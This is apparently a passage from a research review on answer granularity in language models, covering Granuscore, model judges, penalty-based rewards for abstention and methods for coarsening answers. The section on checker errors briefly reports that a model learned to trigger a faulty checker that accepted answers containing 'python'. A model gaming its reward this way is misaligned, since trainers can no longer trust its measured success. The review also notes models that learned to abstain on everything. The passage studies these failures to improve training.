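Ellinger and colleagues first tested whether Granuscore orders pairs of answers the same way as GRANOLA-EQ. They used hierarchies held out from training and compared Granuscore with simpler methods.

| Percentage of pairs in the right order | Within one hierarchy | Across all hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 51.54 | 50.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, rating each answer from 1 to 4 | 81.58 | 76.76 |
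| Distance from the centre alone | 87.86 | 80.82 |
| Granuscore | 89.03 | 83.76 |

Guessing would get about half the pairs right. Comparisons across hierarchies are harder because they include pairs like "skateboarder" and "California", which may have no right order. Using the anchors improves accuracy by only 1 to 3 points over using the distance from the centre alone, and the number of anchors hardly matters. With 33 anchors, Granuscore still ordered 83.37 percent of all pairs correctly.

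The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model often gave several answers the same rating, and the test counts ties as errors. It was also given only three example hierarchies, while Granuscore was trained on thousands made in the same way as those in the test. Granuscore's high scores therefore show that it learned PaLM 2-L's ordering, which is mostly sensible but not a human judgement.

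Two further tests used ordinary text. In 69 percent of 978 scientific papers, a paragraph from the introduction scored coarser than one from the related work section, as expected, because related work sections name particular methods and datasets. However, Ellinger and colleagues chose their method of averaging the scores by trying 63 options on these same papers, and 69 percent is the best result. The second test used sentences that people had rated for specificity. Sentence length alone explained 24 to 52 percent of the variation in the ratings, depending on the source of the sentences, and adding Granuscore explained another 4 to 12 percentage points. This supports the view that granularity and specificity are related but distinct.

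The results that matter most for training come from 16,689 questions in four benchmarks. Six models answered each question in up to five sentences, and another model marked each answer correct, wrong or not attempted. The last row of this table is the first row minus the second.

| Average Granuscore | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
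| Gap | 10.2 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Wrong answers were a little finer than correct ones, which fits the idea that models guess at details they don't know. But the reference answers to those two groups of questions differed in fineness much more than the models' answers did. The models mostly failed on questions that needed a fine answer, and answers to such questions tend to be finer whether they are right or wrong. So the averages do not show that the models would have been right if they had answered more coarsely.

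The gap is also difficult to interpret because it may reflect the length of the answers as well as their vagueness. Wrong answers were 20 points coarser than the reference answers, but the references are mostly a few words long, and a model that writes several sentences adds general nouns that raise its average coarseness.

Ellinger and colleagues tested whether the gap alone could predict failure, meaning a wrong answer or no attempt. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure is assigned a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The gap reached 0.62, a real but weak signal, and part of it comes from refusals, which are easy to recognise without Granuscore. Computing the gap also requires a reference answer, and a trainer who has one can check the model's answer against it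 directly.

### Model judges and human agreement

A language model can also directly compare two answers to the same question and judge which is coarser, so it doesn't have to place unrelated answers such as "skateboarder" and "California" on one scale. Ellinger and Groh tested how closely such comparisons match human judgments, a kind of check that the Granuscore study had lacked.

Two annotators independently compared 200 pairs of answers from three datasets. Each pair had one answer from an original model and one from a version fine-tuned to adapt its granularity. The annotators saw the first sentence of each answer and decided which was finer. They could also say that the two were equally fine or not comparable, or that one was an abstention. They were told to ignore length and factual correctness.

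The annotators gave the same verdict on 68 percent of pairs. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expected if both annotators had used each verdict as often as they did but assigned the verdicts at random. Here it is about 29 percent. The annotators' agreement was 39 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 71, which gives a kappa of 0.55.

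This is low for a task that seems so simple. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people who rated the accuracy of answers against a reference agreed with a kappa of 0.80. The two studies used different material, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that people agree more easily on whether an answer is right than on how coarse it is. Answers to open questions often have no obvious order from coarse to fine. For example, "a Canadian actress" and "a film producer from Toronto" each include a detail that the other leaves out.

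The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. They judged that 162 of the 200 pairs could be ordered or were equally fine-grained. Ellinger and Groh compared four automatic methods against these labels, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model judge.

| Method | Agreement on the 162 pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64% | 0.38 |
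| Granuscore and word count | 70% | 0.48 |
| Model judge | 75% | 0.57 |

Over all 200 pairs, the judge's kappa was 0.62, higher than the 0.55 between the annotators. This doesn't mean that the judge was better than the annotators, because its verdicts were compared with labels that two people had discussed, which should contain fewer slips than either person's first attempt.

Granuscore did surprisingly badly. The annotators called 80 of the 162 pairs equally fine, so a program that always gave that answer would agree with them on 49 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0. Granuscore's agreement was only 9 points higher. One reason is that the GRANOLA-EQ test left out pairs at the same level, so it didn't measure whether Granuscore could recognise equally fine answers. That test also used short phrases, whereas the human check used whole sentences, in which other noun phrases affect the average.

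Word count was useless on GRANOLA-EQ but beat Granuscore here, even though the annotators were told to ignore length. Extra words can make an answer finer, as "14 March" does in "14 March 1879", or they can add an unrelated fact. Ellinger and Groh say their results do not show how much each effect contributed. The choice of pairs may also have favored word count, because the fine-tuned models tended to write answers that were both shorter and coarser. In other answers, length might be a much weaker guide to granularity.

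The combined measure relies mostly on length. It takes the differences between two answers in Granuscore and word count, divides each by its typical size, and adds them with weights of 0.3 for Granuscore and 0.7 for word count. If the total is below a cut-off, the two answers count as equally coarse. An answer with the same Granuscore as another counts as coarser if it is at least five words shorter. "Tony Hawk was born in California" is 11 points coarser on Granuscore and one word shorter than the sentence with San Diego, but the two count as equally coarse because the total falls just below the cut-off.

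### What the errors mean for a reward

A reward that uses one of these measures will sometimes favour the wrong answer. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, mostly in reinforcement learning on problems with right and wrong answers. Random errors mainly slowed learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. (Another model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent.)

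Checker errors are more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the model's true success rate was 0.6 percent at the end of training, compared with 85.6 percent without the fault.

Some disagreements about granularity are probably close to random because the cases are unclear. A judge that errs only on these cases might still be good enough for training. The errors of Granuscore and word count are more harmful because they depend on wording that a model can change, such as the number of words or adjectives. A measure whose kappa of 0.48 comes mostly from length is therefore less useful as a reward than one with the same kappa and scattered errors.

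Reinforcement learning with GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so it needs a measure that ranks individual answers correctly. Over thousands of questions, Granuscore can detect that wrong answers are on average 3.6 points finer than correct ones, but it is unreliable for any single pair. The judge does better on single pairs but is slower, since comparing every pair among eight answers would take 28 verdicts. For dates, training needs neither, because a parser can identify the level of each answer almost without error.

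The judge may also agree with humans less often as training proceeds. Ellinger and Groh tested it on a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. Anyone using a judge's verdicts as a reward would therefore need to keep comparing them with human judgments on new answers.

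## How a reward chooses between a fine answer, a coarse one and none

Ellinger and colleagues end their paper on Granuscore by proposing it as a training signal. They hope that a model trained this way would match the granularity of its answers to its confidence, naming a broader category or period when it is unsure of the details. They give no formula for the reward, and Granuscore alone can't serve as one, because it depends only on an answer's wording.

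Rewarding low scores, which indicate fine answers, would teach the model to give an exact date or town every time, whether or not it knew one. Rewarding high scores would encourage it to refuse, since refusals score coarser on average than real answers. Rewarding the model for matching the granularity of a reference answer would still reward some false answers. For example, "Tony Hawk was born in San Antonio" is false but should score about the same as the correct answer, "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego".

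So the trainer also has to check whether the answer is true, or estimate how likely it is to be. If reference answers are available, the trainer can reward detail only when it is right. Otherwise, the trainer can sample several answers and reward the finest level on which most of them agree, though this fails on errors that the model repeats every time.

The trainer must decide how much more to reward a fine answer than a coarse one, and how much to penalize an error. Research on abstention has mostly dealt with the penalty for errors, in the simpler case where a model either answers in full or declines.

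### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason why models still state guesses as facts. They prove that guessing is never worse than abstaining under this scoring, because "I don't know" always scores 0, while an answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0.

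One of their examples is a question about Adam Kalai's own birthday. They told DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so even the season would have been wrong.

The same grading also discourages coarse answers. Kalai and colleagues compare the bluff "September 30" with the modest "Sometime in autumn". If the grader accepts only the exact date, the modest answer scores 0, the same as "I don't know", even when it is true. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

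OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Percentage of questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Not answered | 52 | 1 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51, and a program that always said "I don't know" would beat both.

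Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty from a confidence target *t* and stating it in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75 percent gives 3, and a target of 90 percent gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) Exam boards have long used such penalties, for example in the Indian engineering entrance exam and in earlier versions of the American SAT.

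Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target stated in the instructions because no single model can be best under every unstated penalty, unless it is always right. The more heavily errors are penalized, the more cautious a model has to be to score well. If the instructions state the penalty, the model can in principle adjust how cautious it is.

### Training models to abstain

In practice, telling a model the penalty has little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. They let the models abstain and told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10 percent of the time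 loses points overall once the penalty exceeds 9 points, so at penalties of 25 and 100 these models would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, with a different λ in each run. With no penalty, the model got 11.4 percent of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With λ set to 10, it got 2.75 percent wrong and abstained on 34 percent.

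This caution reduced the share of correct answers from about 89 to 63 percent, so the model lost about three correct answers for each error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is 10 points, but not if it is 1. Training with a penalty of 1 had a milder effect, with 87.6 percent correct and 6.25 percent wrong.

Too high a penalty can end learning. On logic puzzles, a smaller Qwen model trained with λ = 20 came to abstain on everything. With λ = 10, it was abstaining on 97 percent of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but it recovered. By step 300 it abstained on only 10 percent of them, while still declining more than 95 percent of the hard ones. A likely explanation is that a model is wrong so often early in training that abstaining is its best option. If it then stops answering completely, it never produces the correct answers that would teach it to start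 again.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on several penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for a single penalty. Kalai's idea of one model that adapts to any stated target is therefore harder to achieve than one would expect from the arithmetic.

Results on factual questions are less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward of 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for an error and 0 for abstaining, which is Kalai's reward multiplied by 1 − *t*. They varied how many answers the algorithm compared at a time, whether the model practised each question under one target or several, and whether the reward followed the stated target. None of these changes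 consistently improved the results, though each run used only 504 questions.

They did better by leaving the answering model alone and training a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was right. The system showed the answer if the estimate passed the target and "I don't know" otherwise. For the baseline, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted its probabilities using a separate set of questions. On new trivia questions, the selector raised the share answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, it still scored worse than abstaining on every question. A correct incentive doesn't help much if the model, or whatever system decides when to show its answers, can't tell which answers are right.

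### From one answer to several levels

A hard mathematics problem usually has no coarser answer to fall back on, but a date does. To include such answers, let *g* be the gain for a correct answer at a given level, *c* the penalty for an error, and *p* the chance that an answer at that level is right. Abstaining scores 0. The expected reward for answering is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p*(*g* + *c*) − *c*

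and the best answer is the one for which this is highest, or "I don't know" if it is below 0 for every level.

In reinforcement learning, neither the model nor the trainer has to calculate the expected reward for a fine answer, a coarse one or none, because the average reward for each approaches its expected reward over many questions on which the model is about equally unsure.

The formula has two consequences. An answer beats abstaining only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*), so coarser answers need a higher chance of being right because they earn less. And a fine answer beats a coarse one only if

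*p*(fine) / *p*(coarse) > (*g*(coarse) + *c*) / (*g*(fine) + *c*)

The chance of being right never falls as an answer gets coarser, because an answer with the correct day also has the correct year. With no penalty for wrong answers, the fine answer can be much less likely to be right and still have the higher expected reward. How much less likely depends only on the ratio of the gains for the two answers. As the penalty grows, the fine answer has to be almost as likely to be right as the coarse one.

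Ellinger and Groh score answers with a utility of this form. The gain is the share of information described earlier, measured for dates against a starting range of a thousand years, and the penalty is 1 at every level. An answer that gives the right year but the wrong day therefore scores −1, the same as one that is wrong by centuries. To beat "I don't know", a day has to be more than 50 percent likely to be right, a year 65 percent, a decade 74 percent and a century 85 percent.

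A trainer could also derive *g* from Granuscore, for instance by subtracting the score from 100 and dividing by 100. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" would then earn 0.71 and the version with "the United States" 0.45. On Ellinger and Groh's scale for places, a city earns 1 and a country 0.505, so the difference is about twice as large. Granuscore gives a smaller difference because it averages the place with "Tony Hawk", which is the same in both sentences.

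The choice of reward can change which answer is best. Suppose a model is 76 percent likely to be right about the city and 95 percent likely to be right about the country, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Naming the country then has the higher expected reward under Granuscore (0.38 against 0.30), while naming the city does under information gain (0.52 against 0.43).

### A worked example

This table shows an example in which a model has partial knowledge of somebody's date of birth. The gains are Ellinger and Groh's, but the chances of being right are invented and the calculation is this report's own. The last four columns give the expected reward under different scoring rules. "Exact match" gives 1 point for the full date and nothing for a coarser answer. "Any correct level" gives 1 point for any true answer. Neither has a penalty.

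| Answer | Gain | Chance of being right | Penalty of 1 | No penalty | Exact match | Any correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.30 |
| Month | 0.73 | 0.40 | −0.31 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Year | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.23 | **0.43** | 0 | 0.80 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 0.95 | **0.29** | 0.34 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Century | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0 | **0.99** |
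| "I don't know" | 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every column, but the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under exact-match grading, a guess at the day scores best, although it is wrong 70 percent of the time. When every correct level earns equal credit, the model has no incentive to guess but also no reason to be informative, so the best answer is the century. Under information gain, the year scores best without a penalty, and the decade scores slightly better than the year with a penalty of 1.

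The year and the decade are close enough in expected reward that a modest change in the penalty reverses their order. The year is best when the penalty is below about 0.6, the decade from there to about 4.1, and the century from there to about 18. Beyond that, the model should say "I don't know" even though it is 99 percent likely to be right about the century, because a correct century earns only 0.18 and a 1 percent risk of losing more than 18 points outweighs it.

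Kalai and colleagues describe a different rule, behavioural calibration, under which the model should give "the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident". With a target of 75 percent, that is the year, which is 80 percent likely to be right. But the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) makes *t* the confidence needed to beat abstaining only for an answer that earns full credit. Here the penalty is 3 and a correct year gains only 0.54, so the year would have to be 85 percent likely to be right, and it is worse than abstaining. The decade is the best choice, with an expected reward of 0.19.

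A trainer who wants the same target at every level has to shrink the penalty along with the gain, to *gt*/(1 − *t*). A wrong century then gets a smaller penalty than a wrong day, and whether it should is debatable. Someone who names the day claims to know more, but a wrong century may be the more damaging mistake. InFact and SpeciaRL, two training methods described in a later section, also give credit for correct but coarser answers and involve the same choices.

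### Who should set the gain and the penalty

Information gain is a reasonable default for *g*, but it doesn't account for why the person is asking. We can show this by keeping the same model and a penalty of 1 and changing only what the person needs.

Someone filling in a birthday calendar needs the exact day, and a coarser answer wouldn't help. The model is only 30 percent likely to get the day right, so it should say "I don't know".

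A student completing a table of birth years doesn't need the day. If the year counts as the finest answer, a correct decade earns two-thirds of the reward for a correct year, and the year has the higher expected reward, at 0.60 against 0.58 for the decade.

If someone only wants to know whether the person was born before 1880, "the 1870s" is as useful as the full date. The decade then scores 0.90, well above the other options.

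The result also depends on the starting range. A thousand years is sensible if the person knows nothing, but most people who ask about a modern scientist already know the century. With a range of a hundred years, the decade's lead over the year in the worked example shrinks from 0.06 to less than 0.01. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their utility assumes every day within the range is equally likely and ignores how the value of information varies with context.

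The penalty depends even more on circumstances. Kalai and colleagues say that it would ideally reflect the likely harm from an error, but that this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary penalty as long as the instructions state it. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest values such as 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

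An arbitrary penalty for errors can decide whether a training method appears to work. Ellinger and Groh tested Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, on places of birth and death before and after fine-tuning. With no penalty, fine-tuning lowered its average score from 0.44 to 0.11, because it gave far fewer correct details. With a penalty of 1, its score rose from −0.12 to 0.05, because its errors fell from 56 to 6 percent of answers. These figures imply that the fine-tuned model scores higher only if the penalty is more than about 0.66. A developer who thinks a wrong birthplace does little harm could reasonably prefer the original.

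The company that deploys a model is in the best position to set the penalty for a wrong answer, because it knows whether the model is for trivia or for medicine. The gain for a correct answer has to depend on the question, because the same user may want a birthday at one moment and a century at the next. So it makes sense to train on questions that state or imply their purpose, and to set the gains to match. A single scale for all dates would teach the model to value precision equally whether the user is filling in a calendar or a table of birth years.

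### How people make the same trade-off

Another option is to let people judge the answers and infer the gain and the penalty from their preferences. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants to rank estimates of uncertain quantities. They concluded that people add up two considerations, accuracy and informativeness. For a true value *t*, and an estimate with midpoint *m* and width *w*, the cost of an estimate is roughly

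|*t* − *m*| / *w* + *k* ln *w*

where *k* is the weight a person gives to informativeness. The second term has the same logarithmic form as Ellinger and Groh's gain, so going from a century to a decade is worth as much as going from a decade to a year.

Unlike a fixed penalty, the first term measures the size of an error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. Yaniv and Foster give the example of two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, when there were 159. Both "120–140" and "130–132" are wrong by similar amounts, but the first misses by about 1.5 times its width and the second by 14 times. On this measure, a near miss gets only a small penalty. The range "140–150", which most people preferred to the correct but very wide "50–300", missed by only 1.4 widths. Under Ellinger and Groh's rule, "140–150" would score −1 and the wide range would score above 0.

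A reward based on such preferences would treat 13 March 1879 as nearly right for Einstein's birthday, which is reasonable for most purposes, but it would also reward precise wrong answers whenever the error looked small. Another bias, which Yaniv and Foster point out, is that listeners notice at once whether an estimate is informative but often learn only later whether it was accurate. People rating a chatbot's answers are in the same position unless they check each one.

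People who produce estimates seem to share these preferences. Yaniv and Foster asked 44 students questions such as when the first transatlantic flight took place. They told the students to answer as if a friend had asked, and let them give a century, a decade, a single year or something in between. The students used coarser scales when they knew less. Their answers contained the truth 55 percent of the time, but Yaniv and Foster calculate that only 5 percent would have been right if the students had always used the finest scale.

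Another group of students had to give ranges they were 95 percent sure contained the answer. Their ranges were not significantly wider, and only 43 percent contained the answer. To reach 95 percent, the typical student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. An instruction to be careful affected these students about as little as stated penalties affected the models Mohamadi and colleagues tested.

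Real payments work somewhat better. Goldsmith and colleagues had students choose between a narrow and a wide interval. A wrong answer cost one shekel, and a correct wide answer earned one. A correct narrow answer earned five shekels on half the questions and two on the rest. This is the expected-reward rule with *c* = 1. To earn the most on average, a student should have given the narrow answer whenever its chance of being right was more than a third of the wide answer's chance on the five-shekel questions, or more than two-thirds of it on the two-shekel questions.

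The students moved in the right direction, giving narrow answers to 29 percent of the questions at the higher rate and 19 percent at the lower. But they did not appear to compare the two chances. A rule based on the ratio of those chances predicted 76 percent of the choices, even with the cut-off fitted to each student. The single confidence threshold described earlier predicted far more. That threshold averaged 58 percent at the higher rate and 74 percent at the lower. Choosing answers by such a threshold is close to Kalai's behavioural calibration, in which a speaker gives the most informative answer that feels safe enough.

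The simple rule worked fairly well for them. Their choices were worth 14.6 shekels on average, compared with 9.3 for always giving the wide answer and 3.5 for always giving the narrow one. Adjusting to the payment rate added almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the two rates and recalculated the earnings, they were still 14.0 shekels.

People depart further from the expected-reward rule when they know very little. Under the rule, they would abstain, because the tiny gain from answering can't make up for even a small risk of a penalty. The people Ackerman and Goldsmith studied often gave a doubtful narrow answer instead.

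When the students felt equally sure of a narrow and a wide interval, the wide one was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right. If a model makes the same mistake, a reward based on its confidence rather than on checked answers will push it towards answers that are too fine. In the worked example, if a model estimated its chance of knowing the year at 90 percent instead of 80, its expected reward would be 0.39 for the year and 0.29 for the decade, and it would wrongly choose the year. A trainer who relies on confidence therefore has to check it separately at each level of granularity.

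## Coarsening an answer after it is generated

A developer can also coarsen a model's answers after it generates them, without changing the model. A second program estimates which details in an answer are doubtful and replaces them with something broader. Training a model to give coarser answers is worthwhile only if it works better than this, or as well at lower cost. Some of these programs also produce examples that can be used for training.

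### Combining several answers

Along with GRANOLA-EQ, Yona and colleagues proposed decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), which samples several answers to a question and then uses a language model to identify what they have in common. Given three birth dates for Mark Bils that share only the year 1958, DRAG should return "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, it returns "I don't know". Taking more samples, or sampling with more randomness, makes the answers more varied, so they have less in common and the result is coarser.

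Yona and colleagues compared DRAG with telling the model it could say "I don't know". On PaLM 2-M, the smaller of their two models, both methods reduced wrong answers from 50 percent to about 36 percent. The model declined about 20 percent of the questions with the instruction but only 7 percent with DRAG, which also raised the share of correct but coarser answers from 5 to 20 percent. These figures imply that answers correct at the finest level fell from about 45 to 37 percent, so DRAG also removed some details that the model had right.

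DRAG made the most difference for obscure people and things. As the subject of a question became less popular on Wikipedia, the share of answers correct at the finest level fell steeply, but the share correct at any level soon stopped falling. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know coarse facts even about very rare subjects, though some of the correct coarse answers may be lucky guesses.

PaLM 2 is now an old model, and DRAG is mainly of interest as a baseline and a source of training signals. Ellinger and Groh compare their fine-tuned models with DRAG and use the same kind of agreement between samples to build some of their training examples. Yona and colleagues themselves suggested using DRAG as a reward model.

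### Setting a limit on errors

DRAG gives developers no estimate of how often its answers will be wrong. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) addresses this by using questions with known answers to choose the level of detail.

Their program samples 100 answers to a question and has a language model list the distinct ones, so that "New York City" and "NYC" count as one answer. The program then starts with the most frequent answer and adds the others step by step, which produces a series of nested sets. It adds the most similar answers first, not the most frequent, because similar answers are easier to cover with one description. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the program adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.

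For each set, a language model then writes a claim that fits all the answers in the set and none of the others. In one example from the prompt, somebody believes that the best footballer of all time is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff. The resulting claim is that the best footballer comes from South America. The prompt presents the answers as somebody's beliefs because the model otherwise often ignored answers it recognised as false.

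This gives each question its own series of increasingly broad claims, without a prepared answer hierarchy. The developer chooses how broad a claim to use by setting a threshold, the share of the 100 answers that a claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues test each threshold on a calibration set, a group of questions kept apart from the final test. They accept a threshold only if a statistical test rules out an error rate above their target.

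For example, suppose the target is at most 50 percent errors, and at some threshold 47 percent of the claims are wrong on 2,163 calibration questions (half of SimpleQA). If the true error rate were above 50 percent, the chance of a result this low would be at most

exp(−2 × 2,163 × (0.50 − 0.47)²) ≈ 0.02

so the threshold passes a test at the 5 percent level. With 49 percent errors it would fail. (Jiang and colleagues use a somewhat sharper bound, and testing many thresholds at once calls for a stricter cut-off.)

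With high probability, the error rate on new questions will stay below the target. This guarantee holds even if agreement between samples is a poor measure of confidence, because errors on the calibration questions would then lead to a higher threshold. But it assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, so a threshold chosen on trivia may fail on medical questions. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so a model could meet the target despite being unreliable about dates if it were reliable enough about places.

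The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. Jiang and colleagues had a language model grade each claim and told it not to penalise answers for being too general. Under their instructions, "Something" is acceptable when the correct answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" is acceptable for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A program could therefore meet any target with empty claims, and the guarantee does not cover how useful the answers are.

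### What the guarantee achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the small model Llama 3 8B and used GPT-4o to write the broader claims. Accuracy rose on both SimpleQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches) as the claims covered more of the sampled answers. It stayed just above the guaranteed minimum, so the method was only slightly more cautious than the target required.

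Jiang and colleagues set modest targets on SimpleQA, where the error rates they set out to guarantee ranged from 55 to 95 percent. SimpleQA is hard for a model of this size, and even a claim that covers all 100 answers can be false if none of them is right. When they asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the most common answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". Only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was broad enough to be true.

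When Llama made broad enough claims, it was right more often than GPT-4o, which answers 38.2 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly. But GPT-4o had to give exact answers, so Llama's higher accuracy shows how much easier the coarser task is. It isn't evidence that the smaller model has more knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the method with abstention, using the same 100 samples to decide when to decline. Coarsening did much better on SimpleQA, where the model was confident about very few questions, and improved accuracy more steadily on Natural Questions. But the comparison is odd because it matches declining, say, 60 percent of the questions with giving claims that cover 60 percent of the sampled answers on average. These are different kinds of loss, and a user might prefer exact answers to 40 percent of the questions over a vague answer to every question.

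Jiang and colleagues measured how much information the claims kept by estimating how improbable each claim was given only the question, after hiding people's names. A claim that is easy to predict from the question scores low. The scores fell steadily as the threshold rose, so developers can trade detail for accuracy in small steps. When they instead asked Llama directly to make its answers less specific, it often went straight to words like "someone" or "something".

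### Training a model to rewrite claims

Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues trained a model to imitate the results. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,042 rewritten claims from SimpleQA and 1,728 from Natural Questions. Each example contains a claim, a phrase giving the required confidence, such as "would guess" or "are confident", and the full method's rewrite of the claim at a matching threshold. They trained two more versions on pairs of better and worse rewrites, one with direct preference optimization.

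They tested these rewriters on claims from biographies, which were not in the training data. All the trained versions made the claims more accurate overall, and accuracy rose with the confidence requested. The original Llama did not reliably follow the same instruction.

The rewriter also coarsened some claims more than others. It left "The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776" unchanged at each of three confidence levels that Jiang and colleagues examined. When it was asked to be "somewhat confident" about the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it kept only the year, but at a higher level it produced an empty statement about the date. It replaced the claim that the village of Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district with the claim that it is in a district of Maharashtra, India.

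This method trains for granularity, but in a separate editing step, so the model that answers the question still guesses. The rewriter also loses the guarantee, because its training examples came from calibrated thresholds but nobody calibrated its own output on biographies. The phrase "are confident" therefore does not correspond to a known error rate there.

### Coarsening long answers claim by claim

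A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore proposes coarsening each claim separately, a method called selective abstraction.

The model that writes the answer also coarsens it, through a series of prompts. It splits its answer into atomic claims and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes progressively broader versions. "Born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The model rates these too, and the program keeps the most detailed version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. Finally, the model joins the selected claims into a new text.

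When the model rates the broader versions, the prompt includes its confidence in the original claim and a reminder that anything the claim implies should be at least as likely to be true. This helps prevent inconsistencies, such as more confidence in Warsaw than in Poland, but it does not make the original rating accurate.

Goren and colleagues evaluate the coarsened answer by its risk, which is the share of its claims that a fact-checking program cannot support from Wikipedia, and its coverage, which is the share of the original information that remains. To measure the information in a claim, they count how many things of the same kind the claim fits and apply the logarithmic formula that Ellinger and Groh use for places.

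Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Saying that Alan Turing was born in London therefore gives 39 percent of the information needed to identify one person, and saying England gives 28 percent. Replacing London with England keeps about 70 percent of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

Raising the confidence threshold normally lowers both risk and coverage. Goren and colleagues plot risk against coverage and measure the area under the curve, which is roughly the average risk across all levels of coverage, so smaller is better. If a fifth of the claims were false at every level, the area would be 0.20, or 20 on the scale used below.

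The table gives results for biographies, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test. In that test, three model judges compared unlabeled original and coarsened versions of 20 answers from each model and chose the more useful version of each answer. The answers included biographies and responses to LongFact, a set of long-answer questions on many subjects.

| Model | Area when deleting claims | Area when coarsening them | Reduction | Judges preferred coarsened / original |
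|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 3 / 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 18 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 15 / 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 12 / 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 10 / 3 |

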